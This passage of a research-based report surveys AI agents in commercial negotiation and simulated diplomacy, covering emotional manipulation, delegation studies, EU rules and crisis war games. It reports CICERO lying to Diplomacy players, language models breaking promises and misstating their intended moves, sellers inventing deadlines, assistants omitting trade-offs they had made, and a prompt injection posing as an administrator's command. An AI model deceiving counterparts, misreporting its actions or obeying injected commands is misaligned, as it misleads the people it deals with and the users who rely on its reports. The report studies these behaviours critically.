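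Buyers that stayed angry or disgusted throughout often got better prices than buyers with no emotional instructions. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded to anger and disgust but resisted sadness and fear, while DeepSeek sellers were more susceptible to sadness and fear. Gemini sellers hardly reacted to any constant negative emotion. The evolved sequences got the best average price in all nine pairings, including those with a Gemini seller. As the search progressed in one test, the average discount from the seller's first price rose from 11% after one generation to 42% after five.

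Negative emotions sometimes ended the talks, while positive ones led to more deals, as warm prompts did in the MIT competition. The evolved buyers got low prices and still reached agreement nearly every time.

This is good evidence that written emotion can affect a price, but it doesn't show that the order of the emotions matters. Long and colleagues compared the evolved buyers with buyers that had no emotional instructions or a single constant emotion, but not with buyers that switched emotions at random. In another of their tests, savings rose from 18% to 42% as they made the switching more random, so unpredictability may explain part of the effect. They also tested the buyers against the same sellers used in the search, and other sellers might react differently.

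According to the paper, sellers learned through this process to invent deadlines and make false claims about demand. But only the buyers evolved, so the sellers were presumably using tactics their models already produced.

### Whether an agent is safer without these cues

A counterpart cannot intimidate an agent with a stare or win it over with a smile if the agent has no camera. This gives the agent some protection, because every new channel gives a counterpart something else to fake. A person has to control their own face and voice to hide a bluff, but a program with a synthetic voice can sound angry or sincere whenever its operator wants. Leaving out the camera does not fully protect the agent, however, since the buyers in EvoEmo influenced prices with text alone.

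An agent that can't see faces is probably only slightly worse at catching bluffs, because both people and machines are bad at it anyway. Even diplomats base trust more on years of past behaviour than on an expression at one meeting. The agent loses more when a counterpart is confused or upset. If a supplier hesitated for a long time before accepting 90-day payment terms, a good human buyer would check that the supplier had understood them.

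An agent could ask the same question without knowing what the hesitation meant. If the supplier was only looking for a pen, the question wastes a few seconds, whereas a price change based on the same guess could lose money. So it makes sense to let cues influence what an agent asks but not what it offers. The freight broker of Nguyen and colleagues comes close to this because its pricing formula doesn't include the trucker's anger.

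When a language model sets the price, it is harder to keep emotion from affecting it. A developer can measure the effect by replaying a negotiation with angry and neutral wording, keeping the offers and facts the same, and comparing the agent's next offers. A large difference would mean counterparts could earn money by faking anger.

### European rules on emotion recognition

In the European Union, a firm that wants its agent to read faces or voices has to comply with the AI Act. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. A camera system that looks for bluffs would probably count as emotion recognition, but an agent that infers anger from the wording of a message would not.

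The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. This group of prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Agent Liability EU's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*. An employer's agent can't, for example, infer an employee's emotions from their face during a pay negotiation. It is less clear whether the ban protects a supplier's salesperson, who is at work but employed by a different firm.

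Where the EU AI Act allows emotion recognition, a company that uses it must tell the people exposed to it. *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says this duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, adds that the company must also follow EU data protection law. Systems that detect, prevent or investigate crimes are exempt from the duty to tell people, subject to safeguards. The European Commission adopted guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026.

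The Act also classifies emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which carries heavier duties such as risk management and human oversight. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as biometrics and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

The duty to inform people may also make a bluff detector less accurate. A supplier who knows that software is monitoring for hesitation can rehearse the bluff, while an honest supplier may become nervous and hesitate more.

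## Do users gain by delegating, and would they notice a loss?

A person gains by delegating a negotiation if the agent gets better terms than the person would have, or similar terms with less effort. Most experiments can't measure this because they compare one agent with another. One recent study includes people who bargained without help, and also compares agents that negotiate on behalf of their users with agents that only advise them.

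### Advisers, coaches and delegates

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and knew what each colour was worth to them, but not to the others. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade.

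Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not stop it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see that choice.

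The researchers scored each group by the share it achieved of the largest possible surplus. Groups of people without AI had averaged 0.537 in an earlier study, and simulated groups of only agents averaged 0.595.

| Help available | Change in the group's score compared with no AI | Players who would choose it again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |

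The other 21% of players wanted no help. So players liked the adviser best, but groups earned most with a delegate.

The evidence for the second finding is weak. Zhu and colleagues call the delegate's effect significant in their abstract, but after correction for the three comparisons its p-value is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The players without AI also came from an earlier study. Zhu and colleagues take some reassurance from the delegate coming out ahead for individuals as well as for groups, but the individual effect of 0.028 is just the group effect divided among three players. The group estimate also looks too large, because it would put the delegate groups at about 0.62, above groups made up entirely of agents, even though people used the delegate for only about half of their offers.

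Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's lead to what they call a human filter. The delegate's offers reached the other players unaltered, but players changed 29% of the offers that the adviser wrote for them, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% revised an offer after hearing from the coach, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96% of the time. People tend to propose small, even swaps, which seem fair and safe but forgo possible gains.

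The trade records fit this explanation poorly. Accepted trades that began with AI help were similar in the adviser and delegate games, both in number (158 and 160) and in average surplus (3.20 and 3.29). The offers people made on their own differed much more, leading to 157 trades with an average surplus of 2.68 in the adviser games and 186 trades averaging 3.11 in the delegate games. About 88% of the extra surplus in the delegate games came from these offers made without AI.

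The delegates' good offers may have taught the other players to make better ones, but the adviser games had just as many good AI-assisted trades and no such improvement. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that strong bargainers may have chosen to play by hand rather than give up control. In the delegate games, players who never delegated an offer averaged 0.218, and those who did averaged 0.201. Both beat the 0.179 of players without AI, so delegating may have helped, but not visibly more than playing in the same game as someone who delegated.

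The preference for an adviser may not be a mistake either. The instructions deliberately didn't tell players that the AI was better at the game than most people, and it is reasonable to want a veto over an agent when you don't know how good it is. The adviser was also at a disadvantage because its suggestions took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to arrive. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the delegate acts unless its user objects within a set time. This protects users only if they can recognise a bad offer.

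### When the other side has a better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people would notice a loss when an agent negotiated for them. In December 2025, 69 of the company's San Francisco employees each received $100 to spend and had a short interview with Claude about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them on the office chat system without consulting them again. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and ping-pong balls.

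Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants didn't know about this difference, and only learned which run was real after completing a survey.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all 782 deals in the four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so users with the weaker agent lost roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer bought a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

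If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects almost cancel, and the price changes by 23 cents. An upgrade therefore gets its owner a better price only while the counterpart has a weaker agent. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, but they may just have reached the best items first, rather than found more worthwhile trades. There is no sign that markets with weaker agents traded less, since the real market, where every agent used Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199.

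The participants hardly noticed any of this. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did.

Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents may not realise they are losing out. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are too few to settle it. If 70% of people preferred the Opus result, a test with 28 participants would still fail to detect that preference nearly half the time. People also cared about more than price. Someone who wanted to get rid of a broken bike might be happy with $38, and a duplicate of a snowboard that one employee already owned was a bad deal at any price.

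Anthropic notes that its results resemble those of *The Automated but Risky Game*, which also found that some agents got their users much better terms than others. The overspending in that study is easy to notice, because a buyer whose agent exceeds a $500 budget will see the mistake on the bill. If the agent stays within budget but pays $480 for something it could have bought for $420, the bill won't show that the user lost $60.

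### A better model or better instructions

Users who can't get a stronger model may not be able to make up for it with better instructions. In Project Deal, some employees told their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions for sellers or buyers.

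In a second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 people took part. Half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to make sure everyone went home with a book.

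Agents instructed to be cooperative accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as those instructed to be ruthless, but scored only 0.02 points lower on average. The choice of model mattered about six times as much, with agents running on Opus scoring 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku.

But that score, as Clubic describes it, depends on how Claude ranked the books for each person. When Anthropic asked participants to rank ten books themselves, the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If an agent made 100 swaps, each for a book it ranked higher, and those swaps were like the pairs in the test, its owner would rather have kept the original book in 39 of them. A better negotiator gets more of the books it ranks highly, so some of the 0.12 points probably came from books that the owners didn't especially want. Anthropic found that the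 market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented, so a longer interview might have helped more than a stronger model.

These experiments also tested only a narrow range of instructions. In the MIT competition, where every agent ran on the same model, the large differences in earnings came from the prompts and luck. Anthropic points to a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which how people prompted their agents did affect the results. Telling an agent to be tough is different from giving it a strategy, and few ordinary users would know how to write one.

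### When the agent decides what its user can afford

An agent can also cost its user money without a counterpart doing anything. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials in which assistants recommended flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. All prices were fixed, so the assistants did no bargaining.

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. Each made a request that gave no hint of income, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The assistant could look up the user's profile or, in some trials, read the user's emails. It then recommended five of 200 options. Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The table shows the average difference between users with strong and weak finances for some of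 the models.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

This isn't necessarily bad for the users. A wealthy traveller may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a good human travel agent would take that into account. The study didn't measure whether anyone was worse off.

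Steering is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The paper's discussion describes the $208 difference as the amount above the cheapest option, but it is the gap between the two groups. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. Opus had steered users the most when they stated no preference, so most of its steering disappeared when they asked for the cheapest flight. When assistants did recommend a more expensive flight to a wealthy user who had asked for the cheapest, they rarely mentioned the trade-off.

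Withholding financial information nearly eliminated the gap for flights. Withholding other details, such as the user's job, usually did not do this and sometimes widened the gap. Even without the profile, about a third of the original gap for flights remained when the assistant could read the whole inbox. A user who never states an income may therefore still reveal it by connecting an email account.

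Giving the assistants a maximum price as a number also worked well. In tests by Priyanshu and colleagues, it brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A cap would protect a buyer less in a negotiation because, like a seller's price floor, it leaves most of the surplus unprotected. The agent also needs a target price, but it can follow both figures without knowing how wealthy its user is. We don't yet know whether negotiating agents concede more for rich users. Researchers could test this by changing only the user's finances.

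### From an office market to a real one

Neither of Anthropic's experiments included a group of people who traded for themselves, so they can't show whether the employees would have done better without agents. The median price in Project Deal was $12, and few people would spend long haggling over that, so the cheap goods probably wouldn't have been traded without agents. This is the argument from access again, and it has some support, since 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. However, the participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company, and saying yes didn't commit them to paying.

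The setting may have made the gap between strong and weak agents smaller than it would be elsewhere. The participants were colleagues, some of them wanted to be generous, and Anthropic says it didn't try to make the market especially competitive. A car dealer would bargain harder and could train its agent on thousands of past sales. But people are more careful when the stakes are higher. Someone selling a $20,000 car will probably look up its value first, so a weak agent might not lose them an eighth of the price.

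Newer models have since replaced those used in both Anthropic experiments and the chip game, so the exact dollar figures are out of date, but the inequality will remain if the best models cost more. A Clubic article about negotiation standards that Anthropic is preparing notes that OpenAI offers its personal agents, called dots, only to subscribers on certain plans. It also relays a warning from Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition, that agents could widen existing inequalities if the wealthy get the best ones first, though she thinks they could also help people who never had the time or money for a negotiator.

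Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind share this concern about inequality, and in *Virtual Agent Economies* they consider auctions as one way to allocate resources fairly among agents. Some auctions would reduce the advantage of having a better negotiating agent. For example, if the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each agent does best by bidding what the item is worth to its user, which a cheap agent can do as well as an expensive one. Wealthier users could still bid more, and an agent that misjudged its user's taste would still bid the wrong amount.

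### What a user would need to see

The seller of the folding bike could compare $38 with $65 only because Anthropic had run the market more than once. A seller in a real market sees one price for each sale, and even several sales wouldn't reveal much about the agent's quality, because prices vary for many other reasons.

Project Deal's own figures show how hard the difference is to spot. For the 44 items that both models sold, the average difference of $3.64 and its p-value of 0.011 imply that the difference varied from item to item with a standard deviation of about $9. If it followed a bell curve, Haiku would have got the better price for about a third of the items. The number of items a seller would need to sell through both agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

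(2.8 × 9 / 3.64)² ≈ 48

The average participant made about five deals in the real market. A firm that makes thousands of purchases a year can randomly assign them to two agents and learn within weeks which is better. Consumers, who are the most likely to have weak agents, make too few purchases to do this alone, but a consumer organisation could run the same test with many volunteers and publish the results.

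An outside price is the most useful information for judging a single deal. A seller whose machine went for 61 would know this was a poor result if they saw that similar machines had sold for about 80 last month. The sequence of offers also helps, because an agent that immediately accepted a buyer's opening offer of 61 could probably have got more. For a purchase, the user should also see the cheaper options that the agent passed over.

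This record should come from software that logs the offers, because an agent that made a poor choice may leave it out of its own summary, as the assistants in *Et Tu, Brute?* usually did. The record also has to be short, because reading a full transcript for a $12 item would take longer than the haggling was worth.

Even a complete log doesn't contain the counterpart's limit. If the machine sells for 80, the seller gains 20 over the minimum of 60. That is half the surplus if the buyer would have paid 100, and nearly all of it if the buyer would have stopped at 81. Researchers in these experiments can usually tell the two cases apart because they set both limits. A user can compare the price with the market, but can seldom know how much more this buyer would have paid.

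## What games and simulations show about machines in diplomacy

Researchers study machine diplomacy mostly in games and simulated crises because a border or a ceasefire has no market price to judge it by. In these settings, they can read every private message and compare it with what the player did next.

### CICERO

The usual game is Diplomacy, a board game from the 1950s in which seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Before each turn the players talk in private, and then everyone reveals their written orders at once. An army can usually take a defended province only with support from another unit, often another player's, so everyone needs allies, but no rule makes players keep their promises.

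Meta built CICERO, the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy, including its conversations, at the level of good human players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2022. CICERO combined a language model with a planning engine. The engine predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, assuming that people play as humans do rather than optimally. It then chose a move for CICERO to make and a move for CICERO to seek from the player it was talking to.

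The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 online games, wrote a message that fitted those two moves. Filters removed nonsense and messages that would reveal too much, such as a warning to a player CICERO was about to attack. The engine recalculated its plan as the conversation went on.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who didn't know it was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the points in a game, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game. Each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes, which suits a program that can hold six conversations at once.

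CICERO's designers said they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2024) collects examples that contradict this. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. In another game, its servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

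CICERO's design helps explain how both accounts could be true. CICERO matches its messages to its planned moves, so a message about a move is honest when sent, but the plan can change a minute later. The matching covers only moves, so it doesn't prevent false claims about anything else, such as having a girlfriend.

CICERO's lies don't seem to be why it won. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between people and CICERO, with over 200 hours of human play. CICERO consistently beat people through better tactics, but was poor at persuading and deceiving them. Its victories are therefore weak evidence that a machine could persuade a foreign government.

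### Language models at the same board

CICERO had to be trained specifically for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the board in text that an ordinary language model can read. Each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, though the models still got 6% to 14% of their orders wrong.

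Negotiation didn't clearly help the best players. Without it, OpenAI's o3 beat another strong model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points (one point is worth one supply centre or one year of survival). With negotiation, the lead shrank to 0.65, which could be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) similarly found that o1, an older OpenAI model, ended with far fewer supply centres when it could negotiate, while DeepSeek-R1 did about as well with or without negotiation. The models in that study also tended to keep sending the same kinds of messages after another player had betrayed them.

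Duffy and colleagues measured broken promises in eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises France made, and a second copy checked them against France's next orders. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support another's unit |
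| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues call these betrayals and think the models understand which promises would hurt them most to keep. Some are probably mistakes. The count includes promises that a model failed to act on, and ordinary models often write invalid support orders, so a model that meant to help its ally could still be counted in the last column. Keeping a promise of neutrality, though, may require no order at all. GPT-4o's judgements were also only moderately consistent when the researchers repeated them.

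Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily a model changes sides. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told Turkey to win them over by a prescribed method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The paper's discussion gives success rates of 11% for lies and 31% for a prompt injection that posed as an administrator's command. But according to the chart's caption, the injection succeeded only about as often as the best ordinary method, though it had more than twice the effect on relations.

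Either way, success meant only that a power stopped listing Turkey as an enemy after one round of talks, and that power might still have attacked Turkey. Mistral-Small is also a small model from 2025, and in the tests of shopping agents, stronger models resisted crude injections much better.

### Advice in a crisis

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same language model run eight fictional nations. All five models tested sometimes escalated, and all but GPT-4 seldom de-escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. The researchers suggested, but didn't test, that the models had learned from scholarship that analyses how wars escalate much more than how they end. Those models are now several generations old.

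The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI tested models as advisers. Their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) inserts different countries into 400 scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void because it considers the treaty unequal, and the disputed area holds important natural resources. The model must choose between accepting the border and sending troops to occupy the area. Other scenarios offer a threat of force as a third option.

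Of the seven models, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most cautious. The 70B version of Llama recommended force much less often than the 8B version, so a ministry can't judge a model by its brand. With only two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro advised the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time. When a threat was added as a third option, it mostly chose that. A real adviser could also propose options that the test didn't include.

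The advice also depended on which country was asking. Three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option questions, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The researchers got mostly the same results using only the scenarios that all five countries shared. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, added DeepSeek V3. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. If two rivals consulted the same model about the same dispute, it could therefore advise one to stand firm and the other to hold back.

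This could be a bias or a sensible reading of how those countries differ, and Jensen and colleagues accept that foreign policy questions have no agreed correct answers. Either way, a ministry would want to know about it. CSIS favours using AI in statecraft, and its *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends that governments test models routinely. That seems right, especially since the models it tested date from 2024 and newer versions may give different advice.

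### Twenty-one nuclear crises

A single question can't show how a model reacts to the other side's replies. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises, over a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and the fear of a first strike.

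On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it would do, and then separately chose what it actually did. Both sides acted at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. If a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would make it more extreme, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

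| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic nuclear strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated its less extreme choices. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent backed off only 25% of the time.

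The models also misled each other. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but it went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. This is the opposite of an ordinary bluff, in which a negotiator threatens more than it will do. Claude's opponents could see the pattern in the record but failed to adjust.

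No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list of actions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". His rules make it less puzzling. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would automatically lose territory, and the models could see the results of earlier turns.

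Payne's players also had no way to sign a deal. They could make public statements and conditional promises, but they had nothing to trade under the rules. The Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, ended partly because the United States secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey.

The rules don't explain everything, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. The most worrying result is that the model's typical peak on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out war, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. A ministry that had tested it only in crises without deadlines would have thought it safe.

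Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects. There were also few games. An exact test on GPT-5.2's wins, 0 of 4 against 6 of 8, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The change in how far GPT-5.2 escalated is more convincing than the change in its win rate.

The instructions may also have encouraged some of the drama. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and in some scenarios they told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. That answers the worry that the roles caused the differences between models, but the instructions could still have made both leaders too warlike.

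No people played under these rules, so the results can't show whether human leaders would have done better. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts. This supports Balakrishnan's fear that machines lack the restraint rivals count on, but the models were older than those Payne tested.

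### Trade deals that have to work

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) is a simulation in which signed deals take effect, unlike agreements in Payne's game and Diplomacy, which do not themselves change the game. Six fictional countries trade with each other for five years and negotiate at the start of each year. A program converts what they sign into tariffs and shares of each other's markets, rejects impossible terms, and calculates how much each exporter can deliver. If an exporter can produce 100 tonnes but owes one partner 90 and another 60, and neither has priority, they get 60 and 40.

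A deal can also affect countries that had no part in it. If an importer promises one supplier 30% of its market, the other suppliers share the remaining 70% in their old proportions. At the end, each country gets a score out of 100. Growth and the trade balance each count for 20% of the score, and unemployment, inflation, export targets and import targets count for 15% each.

Every language-model agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. PromptLLM was instructed to reason step by step, and MemoryLLM could also look up earlier events in the same game. TACTIC, the researchers' own agent, added a profile of each counterpart, a plan with a fallback, and a review of what each deal had delivered.

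| Agent | Negotiations that ended in agreement | Average final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| PromptLLM | 75% | 57.1 |
| MemoryLLM | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues argue that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of deals. Their averages don't show this well, because the agents rank in the same order on both measures, and the correlation between the two is about 0.96. Their records of individual negotiations are better evidence. In some, the parties agreed on language too vague for the program to turn into a policy. In others, they signed valid terms that achieved little because the exporter lacked capacity.

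TACTIC learns by keeping notes between games, while the underlying model stays the same. In one game it asked for a larger share of a neighbour's vehicle market, and the neighbour wouldn't agree. In a later game it asked for a modest share of the machinery market and a small tariff cut, and the shortfall in its machinery exports dropped from 22% of the target to 9%. Over 20 games its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that lost its notes after each game reached 65.2.

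TACTIC played all 20 games with the same countries and against the same PromptLLM opponent, which kept no notes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning one opponent's habits, as the adversaries did in *Profit is the Red Team*. TACTIC also held up better than PromptLLM under disruption. Its score fell by 17% when the researchers cut off a technology export and by 25% when they halved an energy exporter's capacity, compared with 32% and 42% for PromptLLM.

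Kong and colleagues say that TradeWar isn't a model of real diplomacy. Its countries are invented, and different weights in the score could change the ranking of the agents. They designed TACTIC and the simulation together, so the agent may suit this game better than other games, and they haven't yet tried other language models. TradeWar is also limited as a model of treaties because signed terms take effect automatically, so a country can fail to deliver if it lacks the goods but can't decide to cheat.

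### What the rules leave out

All these simulations tell the players what counts as success, or at least score them on it. A government often works out what it wants during the talks, as did the cabinet that found it cared more about a reservoir than about the town beside it. An agent in TradeWar doesn't have to decide whether growth matters more than unemployment, because the weights are fixed. Some of the games are also zero-sum, including Diplomacy, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out, and Payne's contest over territory. Such games test how agents compete for a fixed amount, but most treaties exist because both sides can gain.

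Nobody in these games has to get a deal through parliament or explain it to voters. Payne's simulated leaders can order a nuclear strike without any general objecting. The pressures these games leave out can make real leaders more cautious or more aggressive, so it is hard to say which way the omission biases the results.

These games and simulations also mostly lack lasting relations. TACTIC met the same opponent in 20 games, but that opponent had no memory of earlier games. A human ambassador who lies to a neighbour will probably need that neighbour's vote next year, whereas a lie on the last turn of Diplomacy has no later consequences. o3's apparent reluctance to attack its allies lowers its score in the game, but the same reluctance in a real government might be the reason other countries sign treaties with it.

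The wording of the prompt also affects how aggressively models play. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their instructions in three steps to make models attack more and defend less. With the most aggressive version, the share of Mistral-Small's orders that told units to stay put fell from 59% to 24%, and Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from 3 of 10 games to 9 of 10. A measure of a model's aggression therefore reflects the instructions as much as the model.

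Games and simulations can show that a failure is possible and let researchers compare models under the same rules and prompts. Payne's games give a good reason to test any crisis adviser under a deadline, but a foreign ministry can't use them to estimate how often a machine would escalate in a real crisis.

### A more telling test

A better experiment would have people play the roles that the games leave out. One group could act as a cabinet that gives the negotiator instructions and can change them, and another as a parliament that votes on the result. The same countries should meet over a series of disputes, with chances to cheat on earlier agreements and some risk of getting caught. An agent that won the first round by lying would then have to negotiate the second with someone who remembered the lie.

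A study should give the same disputes to experienced diplomats working alone, diplomats with a machine adviser, and machines negotiating by themselves. Judges who don't know which group produced each agreement could then assess the results. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on peace processes, already scores AI advice on conflicts drawn from real life. In its *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), six AI systems advised on three such conflicts. They did better than a year earlier, but none reached the pass mark of 50 points. This tests one-time advice rather than negotiation, but it doesn't limit the systems to a fixed menu of options.

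Researchers should also run each dispute with several differently worded prompts, and assign deadlines at random so that the same dispute appears with and without one. This takes many more games than Payne had. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a deadline raises the rate of some dangerous action from 25% to 50%, they would need about 58 games with a deadline and 58 without. Some of the opponents should be programs that have searched for the agent's weaknesses, since a hostile state would do the same.

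Playing that many games with human cabinets and parliaments would be expensive. A ministry could start more cheaply by testing the machine during real talks where little is at stake, such as those on a fishing quota or a visa agreement. The machine would recommend each move without the negotiators seeing it, and experts could later compare its recommendations with what the negotiators did. This would reveal bad advice, such as a needless threat or a concession nobody had asked for, but not how the other side would have responded to the machine's moves.

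## Who is bound when an agent is deceived?

In the machine sale, the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100. Suppose the seller's agent agrees to sell at 40, which leaves the seller 20 worse off than keeping the machine. Whether the seller has to hand it over depends largely on how the agent came to accept 40. The agent may have mixed up its figures while dealing with an honest buyer. The buyer may have lied, for example by claiming that the manufacturer had recalled the model. Or the buyer may have used prompt injection to give the agent a false instruction.

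### Whose offer it was

In law, an "agent" is a person who can make contracts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. In common-law countries, an agent can have actual authority, which the principal has given the agent, and apparent authority, which the principal has led outsiders to believe the agent has. A salesman whose employer privately forbids sales below 60 has no actual authority to sell at 40. The sale can still bind the employer, because customers may reasonably assume that a salesman can set prices. A customer who knew about the limit couldn't rely on that assumption.

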